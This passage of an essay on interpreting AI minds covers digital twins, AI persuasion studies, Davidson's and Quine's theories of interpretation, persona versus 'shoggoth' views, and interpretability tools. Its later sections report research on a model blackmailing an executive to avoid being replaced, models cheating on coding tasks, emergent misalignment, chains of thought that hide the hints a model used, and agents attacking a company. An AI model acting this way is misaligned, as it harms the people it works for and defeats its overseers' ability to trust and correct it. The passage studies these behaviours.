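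Even perfect predictions would not explain why people choose as they do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for human thought. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching human behaviour is a sign that a model shares human mechanisms.

But a good predictor can help people find an explanation. Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment where people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people counted the good ratings and used the best expert to break ties. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this rule got wrong. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable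 expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of the two considerations, which fitted the data as well as Centaur did. The new rule is an explanation at Marr's algorithmic level that a person can read and that doesn't mention neurons.

### Copies of individual people

Groups are easier to predict. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), researchers predicted how members of various groups would divide among the possible answers to a survey question. On questions they had held back, about 4.5% of a typical group would have had to change their answers to match the prediction. This was only a small improvement on the error of about 5.6% from assuming that each group answered like its whole country.

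A *digital twin* is a model built to answer new questions as one particular person would. In the best-known favourable study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues recorded two-hour interviews with about a thousand Americans. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, as the interviewee would. According to *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, the twins reproduced participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own when asked again.

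*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that the 85% score is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's accuracy in repeating her own answers two weeks later. If she gives the same answer 80% of the time, a twin with a score of 85% matches her on only 68% of the questions. The adjustment is reasonable because a twin can't be expected to predict her better than she predicts herself. *Synthetic Personalities* also describes twins based on 2,058 people's answers to hundreds of questions, with an accuracy of about 72% before the adjustment and 88% after it.

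*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) is much less encouraging. It found that a detailed record of a person added almost nothing to a digital twin's accuracy beyond demographic facts such as age and sex. Twins given the detailed record scored 0.748 and twins given only demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even random answers scored 0.629, because accuracy was measured by how close an answer came to the person's own.

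The studies used different questions, and a two-hour interview may reveal things that questionnaires do not. Some of the favourable results may also reflect good guesses about people in general. Most people are fairly close to average on most personality traits, so a system that predicts the average for everyone will usually be close, but it will be badly wrong about anyone unusual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models did little better than predicting the average when they estimated personality scores from people's writing. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, for some traits.

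AI prediction of individuals is promising but unproven. It would help to know how well a close friend could predict a person's answers to the same questions. If friends also score around 70%, the twins are missing little of what people know about each other, at least as far as surveys can show.

### Persuasion

If an AI could change people's minds better than other people can, that might suggest it understood them better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared several language models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far the human persuaders moved participants' ratings, compared with a chat about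 something unrelated, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift by humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters again, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. But when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on a new donation was too small to detect.

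The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote rather than special insight into the person. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation, whether or not they were true, was a very good predictor of how far people's views moved. The researchers had also told the AI to rely on information, so it didn't have to work out this strategy itself.

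It is also unclear whether knowing more about the individual would have helped. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results. Matz and others found in 2024 that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive, while Hackenburg and others found in 2025 that personalising messages made little difference.

Even so, the slowed-down AI tied with the coached debaters, who had years of practice and could use their own minds as models of the listener's. If sharing the listener's mental mechanisms gives a persuader a large advantage, that advantage should have appeared in this comparison. It might still appear face to face, or between people who know each other well.

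### After 36 hours awake

Suppose the guest got up at 6:10 on Monday morning and hasn't slept since. It is 18:10 on Tuesday, and she has been standing on the right platform for ten minutes. She wants to get to the dinner and knows which train to take, so an observer using the intentional stance would be certain that she will board it. Instead she stares at the departure board while the doors close. If the observer concludes that she secretly wanted to stay away, he has invented a reason for a lapse of attention, as he would if he mistook a reflex for a decision.

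She was probably less alert at five in the morning, after 23 hours awake, than she is now. Adding a rule that people get less alert the longer they stay awake would imply the opposite. In 1982 the sleep researcher Alexander Borbély proposed a model that explains the difference. Pressure to sleep builds up during waking hours, while a daily clock in the brain promotes wakefulness more at some times than others. At five in the morning the clock does little to keep her alert. By early evening the pressure is higher, but the clock counteracts much more of it.

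An AI with enough hourly records of sleepless people could learn this pattern without Borbély's theory. It would have more trouble if something happened to the guest that its records didn't cover, and Landgrebe and Smith's warning about new conditions applies most strongly there. Suppose she has just flown in from Tokyo and the AI has never seen data on jet lag. If it had only a table of past cases, it wouldn't know which entries still applied, but a model of the two processes would let it shift the clock by eight or nine hours, leave the sleep pressure unchanged, and make a reasonable prediction.

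The AI could do this with two curves and the time difference, without modeling any neurons. But if she had taken a new drug to stay awake, the AI would have to know which chemical signals in the brain the drug affects and what those signals normally do.

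## Interpreting an AI from what it says and does

Suppose the man in the kitchen asks an AI how to treat his burn. It tells him to hold his hand under cool running water for twenty minutes and says it is sorry he is hurt. He understands every word. A guest who said this would probably feel sorry, but he can't tell from the words what, if anything, plays that role in the AI. Like the AI with the woman on the platform, he can observe what the other does but doesn't share the mechanisms behind it.

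### The lion and the computer

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. Just before this, he described coming to a country with entirely strange traditions, where we might master the language and still not understand the people. He didn't explain the remark about the lion. On the usual reading, words get their meaning from the activities and reactions that surround them, which Wittgenstein called a form of life, and a lion's form of life is too unlike ours for us to understand what it says.

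We could probably understand a talking lion, though Wittgenstein said we couldn't, because lions get hungry, feel pain and guard their young. If one said "I'm hungry" while staring at a zebra, we would know what it meant. A language model is nearly the opposite case. It learned our words from people who used them in the course of their lives, but it doesn't eat or host guests. Its user is more like the traveller Wittgenstein describes, who knows a foreign country's language perfectly and may still misunderstand its people.

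The title of *If a Computer Could Speak, We Could Not Understand It* (Goodrich, 2025) echoes Wittgenstein's remark about a lion, though Goodrich never mentions Wittgenstein or the lion. Wittgenstein's lion would mean something we couldn't grasp, whereas Goodrich, an American lawyer, thinks a talking computer means nothing, because no machine is conscious. He compares language models to the alien hunters in the film *Predator*, which imitate human voices to lure their prey.

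Goodrich also argues that people understand AI less well once they imagine a self inside it. One user asked ChatGPT what it would do as a "Super AI" without restraints, and it proposed forced migration and compulsory brain implants. Many readers seem to have thought this revealed its plans. Goodrich says it was drawing on the hundreds of stories people have written about such an AI. He is probably right about that reply, but if so, people can understand some of what a computer writes, as long as they don't assume it reveals the computer's plans.

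His evidence that the machines know nothing is weaker. He tried questions from a 2024 paper called *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*, and the model he used got every one right. He suspects that an engineer had added the paper to the training data, though he admits he doesn't know. If he counts wrong answers as evidence that a model doesn't understand, but dismisses right answers because it may have seen the questions, no result could count against him. He could have tested his suspicion by writing new questions of the same kind.

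Goodrich also assumes that a system without experience can't believe or want anything. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, partly avoids this dispute by talking about models and goals instead. He suggests that even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. People could find out what an AI represents and aims at in this sense without first settling whether it is conscious.

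### Starting from nothing

The American philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson asked how anyone could come to understand a speaker, starting with no shared language. Their answers are the main reason to think Wittgenstein was wrong to say that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it.

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist visiting people whose language is unrelated to any she knows. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "Gavagai". She guesses that it means "rabbit", and tests this by asking "Gavagai?" when rabbits are around and when they aren't, and noting whether people agree. Quine called this radical translation. But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit parts still attached to it, and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so she can't tell by pointing which of these the word means. She could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one,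 but first she would have to translate "same", and she could adjust that translation to suit any of her guesses. Quine concluded that several incompatible translations could fit all the possible evidence, and that nothing would make one of them the correct one.

Davidson's version, set out in "Radical Interpretation" (1973), covers beliefs as well as words. The interpreter could work out a man's beliefs from what he said if she knew what his words meant, or work out what his words meant if she knew his beliefs, but at the start she knows neither. According to *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019), she can't ask him to explain himself, so she has to rely on the objects and events that make his statements true.

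Davidson thought an interpreter could at least tell which sentences a speaker, Kurt, held true, and when. If Kurt sincerely says "Es regnet" when it is raining near him, and not otherwise, she can hypothesize that "Es regnet", said by a person at a time, is true if and only if it is raining near that person at that time. She then looks for a theory of how Kurt's words combine that gives the conditions under which every sentence he might utter is true.

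This works only if Kurt is usually right about the weather. If he might be wrong nearly all the time, "Es regnet" could just as well mean that it is snowing, or that the shops are shut, because any meaning will fit what he says if his beliefs are strange enough. Davidson therefore required the interpreter to assume that most of a speaker's beliefs are true and reasonable by the interpreter's own standards. He and Quine called this the principle of charity, and Davidson held that interpretation couldn't begin without it. The principle still allows for many mistakes. A woman can believe that whales are fish, but if she also believed that they had feathers and grew on trees, it would no longer be clear that her belief was about whales.

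In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Davidson argued from this that the idea of a wholly untranslatable language makes no sense. To regard some noises as speech, we have to suppose that the speaker holds some sentences true and utters them for reasons. Our evidence for that comes from interpreting some of them successfully, so any evidence that the noises were completely untranslatable would also be a reason to deny that they were speech. Davidson also thought we can't understand what "true" means for a language apart from translating it, as when we say that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining. He therefore rejected the suggestion that the alien's sentences could be mostly true even though nobody could translate them.

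Critics think Davidson confuses what exists with what we could recognise. Suppose two alien ships exchange radio signals, and each then builds half of a machine that fits the other half exactly. We would have good reason to think the signals were a language before we had translated any of them. Davidson could answer that we had already begun to interpret them, since we would take the aliens to want the machine and the signals to describe its parts. That seems right, but it shows how little interpretation his argument requires. The argument rules out a mind that nobody could interpret at all, but not one that people can interpret on some subjects and not on others, or one with particular concepts that match none of ours, which a later section discusses.

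### A speaker who already knows English

An AI answers in the interpreter's own language, but taking its English at face value is still a hypothesis about what it means. As Quine said, radical translation begins at home. The hypothesis usually works, but *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a Claude model running a vending machine business that told a customer it would deliver products in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. These claims are easy to understand, but it isn't clear what Claude believed when it made them.

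Davidson's interpreter also has to tell which sentences a speaker holds true, and this is surprisingly hard with language models. When researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it wrote in its chain of thought that this was correct. It then began its answer by calling the statement incorrect, before reversing itself and apologising. Marks and colleagues attribute the error to a strong tendency to answer "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. A person who did this would seem confused or facetious. The interpreter has to decide which of the model's three statements to count as showing what it holds true, and she can attribute a sensible view of arithmetic to Claude only by ignoring one of them.

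She also may not share surroundings with the AI. She and Kurt can both see the rain, but if she tells a chatbot that it is raining, the chatbot responds only to her words. This is less of a problem when an AI works on a computer. If, over hundreds of cases, the AI reports that a program has passed its tests when it has and not when it hasn't, she has the kind of evidence Davidson wanted.

Charity is easy to apply to a current model's factual answers, since most of them are true, but it is much less safe with motives. Developers reward replies that people find helpful and honest, so a model will tend to produce sentences that make it look reasonable, whatever else is going on inside it. An interpreter who assumes that the model is reasonable will then keep finding apparent confirmation. People also hide their motives behind polite phrases, as the man did with "I'm fine", but he was not selected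 from millions of variants for how much listeners liked his remarks.

Observing what an AI does helps in interpreting it, because its conduct can conflict with what it says about itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says in *An Alien Mind* that the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but did other things that were out of bounds and against the spirit of the values they had learned. An observer who had only asked the agents about their values might have credited them with a general principle, but after seeing what they did, she would conclude that they had something narrower.

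The interpreter could also use evidence beyond behaviour. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis restated Davidson's problem for an imaginary man called Karl, and gave the interpreter every physical fact about him, including what happens in his brain. Chalmers points out that researchers can get much closer to having all the physical facts about an AI than about a real person.

### Meaning from history and surroundings

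Even an interpreter who does everything right will fail if the AI's states aren't about anything. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reply to this worry in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They start from externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. In Saul Kripke's standard example, a schoolchild who knows almost nothing about Aristotle can still refer to him, because a chain of speakers connects her use of the name to him.

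Philosophers developed such theories for people, and they often mention human intentions or perception. Cappelen and Dever propose removing whatever is peculiar to humans and applying the rest to machines. When a bank's system labels a loan applicant "high risk", for example, the label can be about the risk that she won't repay, because of how people built and trained the system and what they use it for. Nobody has to find a definition of risk inside the network, and the system doesn't need a body or feelings.

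Davidson also came to think that what a speaker means depends partly on the speaker's history. In a 1987 lecture, he imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact replica of him. The replica would chat with his friends as he did, but he denied that it would mean anything by its words, because it had never learned them from anyone. Many philosophers find this hard to believe. If he is right, a language model has a better claim to mean something than the replica does, because its use of words comes from ours.

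The harder problem is that an AI's history often supports more than one interpretation. Chalmers groups the main theories of content by whether they appeal to what normally goes with a state or to what the state is used for, and says that neither seems enough alone. Suppose a state in an assistant is active when the assistant is about to give a good answer. In training, most good answers were true, and most were also approved by the raters. The state could therefore represent truth or approval, and it drives the same replies in either case.

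Telling whether an assistant aims at truth or at its raters' approval looks like Quine's problem of telling whether a word refers to rabbits or to rabbit parts, but it matters more in practice and should be easier to solve. The two aims call for different answers whenever the raters believe something false. If the assistant then gives the answer the raters believe, though it shows elsewhere that it knows the true one, approval is the better interpretation.

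Externalism also leaves out much of what people want to know. For example, someone refused a loan already knows that "high risk" is about repayment. She wants to know why the system applied the label to her, and the system's history with the phrase can't explain that.

### Minds too strange to interpret

Murray Shanahan, a cognitive scientist who works on AI, approaches the question by asking what minds could exist. In Edge's *The Space of Possible Minds*, he explains that the space of possible minds includes animals, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. In *Conscious exotica*, an essay whose opening appears on RealClearBooks, he credits the phrase to the philosopher Aaron Sloman, who in 1984 invited scholars to describe this space.

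Shanahan compares minds by how human-like they are and how much capacity for consciousness they have. He uses "conscious exotica" for beings that are conscious but extremely unlike anything in earthly biology. Even stranger beings would fall into what he calls the "void of inscrutability", where nobody could tell whether they were conscious. He thinks the way to find out about an exotic being is to spend time with it in a shared world, as a diver might get to know an octopus.

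Davidson would deny that there could be a mind we had no way of interpreting, whereas Shanahan allows for the possibility but says little about what such a mind might be like. In practice they agree on a good deal, since both hold that understanding another creature depends on sharing a world with it.

Language models are hard to place because they converse much like humans but are built very differently. According to Closer to Truth's *Shanahan's Embodied Insights from Disembodied Minds*, Shanahan now asks whether any conception of consciousness could fit something as exotic as a chatbot and still survive philosophical scrutiny. He puts such a conception at the very edge of the void. A chatbot's beliefs and goals aren't necessarily as obscure, and people may be able to tell what a system is trying to do long before they can say whether it feels anything.

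### A character, or an alien playing one

Lewis's interpreter knew that Karl was one person. A language model can write as a pirate and then as a physicist, and contradict itself even though each character is consistent. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that philosophers who ask which part of such a system might count as an individual have paid too little attention to these personas. An interpreter of a language model also needs to know whether she is interpreting the persona or the network.

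Marks and colleagues think someone interpreting an AI usually needs to consider only its persona. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. If a story says that Linda wants a reference from David, who secretly wants the same job, predicting the next line requires some model of what each of them wants. Pre-training thus produces something like an author who can write many characters. The 2022 essay *Simulators* had already proposed this idea. According to Marks and colleagues' *persona selection model*, post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character. They think it makes sense to describe the Assistant in human psychological terms, even if it doesn't make sense to describe the network that way.

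They state the model in terms of probability. After pre-training, the network implicitly holds many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. A training example in which a user writes *x* and the Assistant replies *y* favours the characters who would have replied *y*. For any two characters A and B, Bayes' rule gives

new odds of A against B = old odds × P(*y* | *x*, A) / P(*y* | *x*, B).

This would explain a result called emergent misalignment. When researchers trained models to slip security flaws into code that users had asked for, the models also began to express a desire to harm people. They did not do so when the training prompts asked for insecure code, although the code was much the same. Someone who writes insecure code unasked may well be malicious, while a helpful person might write it on request.

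A reader commenting on *The persona selection model* objected that its supporters could have explained the opposite result equally well. If a model had stayed friendly after training on insecure code, they could have said that most people who write such code are careless. One of the essay's authors replied that the insecure code in the training examples looks deliberate.

The formula shows what they disagree about. Suppose careless programmers outnumber malicious ones by 99 to 1, but a malicious programmer is 10% more likely than a careless one to write each example. After 100 examples, the odds of malice have grown by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, to roughly 139 to 1. If both are equally likely to write each example, carelessness remains the more likely explanation however long the training lasts. So the theory makes a firm prediction only if someone estimates beforehand how much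 more likely one is than the other to write each example. The reader was right to ask for predictions made in advance, but admitted that another case was harder to explain away. In that case, models trained to use outdated names for birds started answering other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and one claimed that the United States had 38 states.

The rival picture takes its name from the shoggoths in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. As Lambert recounts, they were bred as servants but gradually developed minds and rebelled. On this view, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant because doing so serves its own aims, and it might one day stop. Someone who understood the Assistant perfectly could still be wrong about what the system would do.

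Marks and colleagues call the opposite extreme the operating system view. On this view, the network has no aims and merely runs the character, as the laws of physics "run" a person. They also describe positions in between. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play Alice as a liar, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob would be telling the truth and Alice would never be questioned, so an interpreter who studied the characters one at a time would not find a lie, even though the system as a whole would be deceiving its users.

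### What would tell them apart

One observation counts against the strongest shoggoth view. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation, the model treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. It didn't write a poem or pursue any goal. An agent that was only playing the Assistant might have shown some purpose of its own when it stopped playing the part, unless it had a reason to hide that purpose.

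A coin-flip test is harder to interpret. Researchers wrote a message in which a user promised to flip a coin and give Claude a dice problem on heads or a request to help poison a city's water on tails. They stopped the message just before the result and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before post-training, the same network typically put the chances near 50% across many versions of the test. Claude was writing the user's words, so the preference wasn't confined to the Assistant's lines. It might belong to an agent behind the Assistant, or the Assistant's traits might have spread to everything the network writes, which would be compatible with the operating system view.

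Role play raises the same difficulty. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models play characters from books and scripts, and compared each choice with the model's choice without the persona. In three out of four cases, the model's usual choice was acceptable for the character. In the others, the model was more cautious than the character. Something besides the character clearly influenced the choices, but we would expect a trained assistant to be cautious, so this tells us little about an alien.

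*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that post-trained models predict the next word more confidently when they read text they wrote themselves, even if they wrote it as a pirate or a scientist. The effect was strongest when a model both wrote and read as the Assistant, and it was absent before post-training. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) concludes that if a model has a "self", it is the Assistant. A writer can keep the same habits across characters without any secret purpose, so the first paper's finding fits the persona view at least as well as the shoggoth view.

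Better evidence would come from a goal that the Assistant doesn't share. Suppose researchers suspected a model of seeking computing power for itself. They could have it play a monk, and then a tired accountant, and give each a chance to obtain some by acting against what that character wants. If both took it, but didn't when the network played the same parts before post-training, an agent behind the characters would become more plausible. If the behaviour depended on the character, the persona view would become more plausible. A clever enough shoggoth might recognise the test and play both parts faithfully, so behaviour alone could never fully rule one out. Marks and colleagues are undecided between the views, and think most of the evidence so far fits several of them.

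The answer may also change with training. *The persona selection model* suggests that much longer post-training could produce aims that owe less to any persona. One commenter on the paper instead expects heavy training to gradually distort the Assistant until the character and the network can no longer be told apart. An interpreter might then face a character that has nothing separate behind it and no longer resembles anyone in human writing.

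### Two uses of "alien"

Pachocki also has doubts about relying on a persona. He says a model that starts with generally good thoughts can learn to bend them to reach its goal if developers train it hard enough on very difficult tasks. He believes this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

He claims less than his title, *An Alien Mind*, which suggests something beyond human understanding. He doesn't use the word "alien" again until near the end, where he warns of "an alien intellect exceeding our own". He describes AI as a very complex system that works through abstract concepts and can simulate facets of human behaviour. Researchers can find small mechanisms in it, as neuroscientists do in brains, but can't yet fully describe how the whole system behaves. AI comes from a different process than human intelligence, so he thinks nobody should assume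 that it follows human principles or extends them to new situations as a person would. He doubts that people will soon have a good theory of how it does extend them, at least without help from more powerful AI. He is describing what researchers know in 2026, and he leaves open whether they could learn more.

He still describes his aim in human terms, as an AI that acts with honesty, integrity and love for humanity. This is consistent, since developers can want a system to have human virtues without assuming it already has them. But they would need a way to tell when they had succeeded.

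The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that a model's fluent answers are evidence of human-like reasoning. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and thinks we lack adequate ways to measure it. She also applies the phrase to babies and animals, which psychologists have learned to study without being able to question them, so an intelligence can be alien in her sense and still be open to investigation.

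Her cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner, or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Without realising it, questioners tensed slightly as Hans tapped and relaxed when he reached the right number, which was his cue to stop.

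Users can give a language model hints in the same way. If the man in the kitchen writes, "This burn doesn't need a doctor, does it?" and the AI agrees, it may be responding to his description of the burn or to what he hopes to hear. To check, he can start a new conversation, describe the burn in the same words, and ask, "This needs a doctor, doesn't it?" If the AI agrees again, its answer probably depends on how he asks, and he still doesn't know whether to see a doctor.

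## Reading an AI's internal states

The man in the kitchen can only reword his question and compare the answers. A researcher with access to the network could also examine its internal states as it processes his message, and try to find out whether its answer depends on his burn or on what he hopes to hear. Examining these states is the most direct route to a mechanistic understanding of an AI.

In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau says that neuroscientists can spend five years looking at a handful of neurons, while researchers in his own field can look at billions of neural signals within minutes. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that an experimenter can set a particular representation in a network whose weights are public and then ask the network about it, which she can't do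 with a person.

The study of the games console chip showed that having the data doesn't make it easy to understand. Bau thinks most questions about how a network works reduce to asking what information its activity contains and what the network uses that information for. These are separate questions because a network may hold information that doesn't affect its answer.

### Turning numbers into concepts

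As a language model processes text, it stores a long list of numbers for each token, which every layer of the network updates. The numbers at a given layer are the model's *activations*. A concept such as anger usually corresponds to a pattern across thousands of these numbers rather than a single number, and the pattern can be strong or weak.

The simplest way to look for such a pattern is a *probe*. A researcher runs the model on a few hundred angry messages and a few hundred calm ones and records the activations. She then trains a simple classifier, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results, to tell the two groups apart. If it also works on new messages, the activations contain information that distinguishes angry messages from calm ones. The classifier might be detecting exclamation marks instead of anger, so she should include some calm messages that have them.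 Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information it detects.

To learn that, she has to intervene. She can subtract the average activations for calm messages from the average for angry ones, which gives a vector *v* that roughly represents anger. While the model is running, she replaces its activations *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength, a technique called *steering*. If this makes the model's replies angrier, and adding a random vector of the same size doesn't, the pattern influences what the model writes.

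Probes and steering work only for concepts that somebody thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* can suggest others. It is a second network that learns to represent the model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set, and to rebuild the activations from them. Training penalises it for rebuilding the activations inaccurately and for using too many features at once. Researchers then read the passages on which a feature is most active and label it, for example as "Texas".

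Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a related tool with 30 million features to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model was using Texas as a step, although the researchers also found a shortcut leading more directly from Dallas to Austin.

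A *natural language autoencoder* replaces the features with ordinary sentences. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have preserved much of the information. The description might still mislead a human reader, since the two models could come to use some words with meanings that people don't know.

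### Words a model is ready to use

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that looks for concepts a model is ready to put into words. A small change to the activations at one layer spreads through the later layers and alters which words the model is likely to write. A table called the Jacobian records how much each number at the last layer changes in response to a small change in each number at the earlier one. The researchers averaged these tables over a thousand prompts:

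*J* = average of ∂*h*(last layer) / ∂*h*(earlier layer).

The researchers' method, which they call the Jacobian lens, multiplies an activation by *J* and then applies the model's own final step for turning activations into words. This produces a ranked list of words. The averaging picks out what the activation tends to make the model say in general, rather than what the model happens to say next.

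When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it counted to five, while the lens listed words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts", none of which appeared in the output. In tests of how the model behaves under pressure, the lens sometimes listed "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed these representations, the model could behave badly in ways it hadn't before. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens listed "secretly" and "trick". These results are impressive, but a telling word is easier to recognise when one already knows what a model was trained to do.

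The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be made by combining a few of these word patterns, and they compare it to a global workspace. According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Anthropic reports that once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can similarly use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it got much worse at complex reasoning.

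The J-space seems to contain some of the most important steps in a model's reasoning but only a small part of its processing. It also differs from the brain's workspace, which relies on signals passing back and forth between regions, whereas activity in a language model passes through the layers once for each token. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation that reproduces a small example on an open model, says the work doesn't show whether Claude has experiences.

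### How a model adds 36 and 59

People learn at school to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku did this sum, they found two paths running in parallel.

One path estimated the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other path worked out the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model gave that answer without carrying a digit.

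The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They checked that the same features were active when the question came up in conversation, so the model hadn't switched to the method it described.

The explanation describes a valid way to add, but not the one the model used. Lindsey and colleagues think this is because the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add because training strengthened whatever connections led to right answers. Training didn't require the explanation to match the method. Similarly, the shoppers who praised the knit of identical stockings gave an explanation that didn't match how they had chosen.

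Tracing the mechanism also showed that the feature for adding a 6 to a 9 was active in many texts that don't look like arithmetic, which nobody would have learned by asking the model. In one, the model was predicting the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal started in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two 9s, the model predicted 1998 instead.

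### Reading the chain of thought

The model answered the sum first and then explained how it had done it. A reasoning model writes its chain of thought before answering and can use that text to reach the answer, so the text is more likely to describe the real process. In a long calculation, for example, the model may need to read an intermediate result it wrote down earlier.

A model's chain of thought can leave out what influenced its answer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a question. The models used the hints but acknowledged doing so in only a minority of their chains of thought. A user who read one would often see what looked like independent reasoning, even though the answer had come from the hint.

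Bau thinks the chain of thought shows part of what a model is doing and is worth checking, but he gives two reasons not to trust it completely. Unless developers train models to write readably, the text can drift into a mixture of languages or a private jargon. Training models not to write offensive or biased things may also remove a bias from the text without removing it from the processing. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than before.

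### A pattern called "desperate"

Anthropic's work on emotion gives a clearer case of an internal state that affects a model's behavior without appearing in its text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations as it processed that emotion's stories, then subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

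The vectors responded to more than emotional words. The "afraid" vector became more active as the dose of Tylenol a user said he had taken rose to dangerous levels, although only the number had changed. The vectors also affected the model's choices. The researchers had the model choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and they rated each activity from the results, as chess players are rated from their games. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

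Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a more alarming test in which an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Across several similar scenarios, the model used blackmail 22% of the time. Strengthening its internal representation of "desperate" raised the rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. A moderate increase in "anger" also led to more blackmail, but at high levels the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

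Strengthening "desperate" also made the model cheat more often on programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. Weakening "calm" increased cheating by the same amount, and the model wrote outbursts in capital letters as it cheated. When the researchers strengthened "desperate", however, the model's reasoning in some cases looked composed and methodical, so someone reading only the text would have had no warning.

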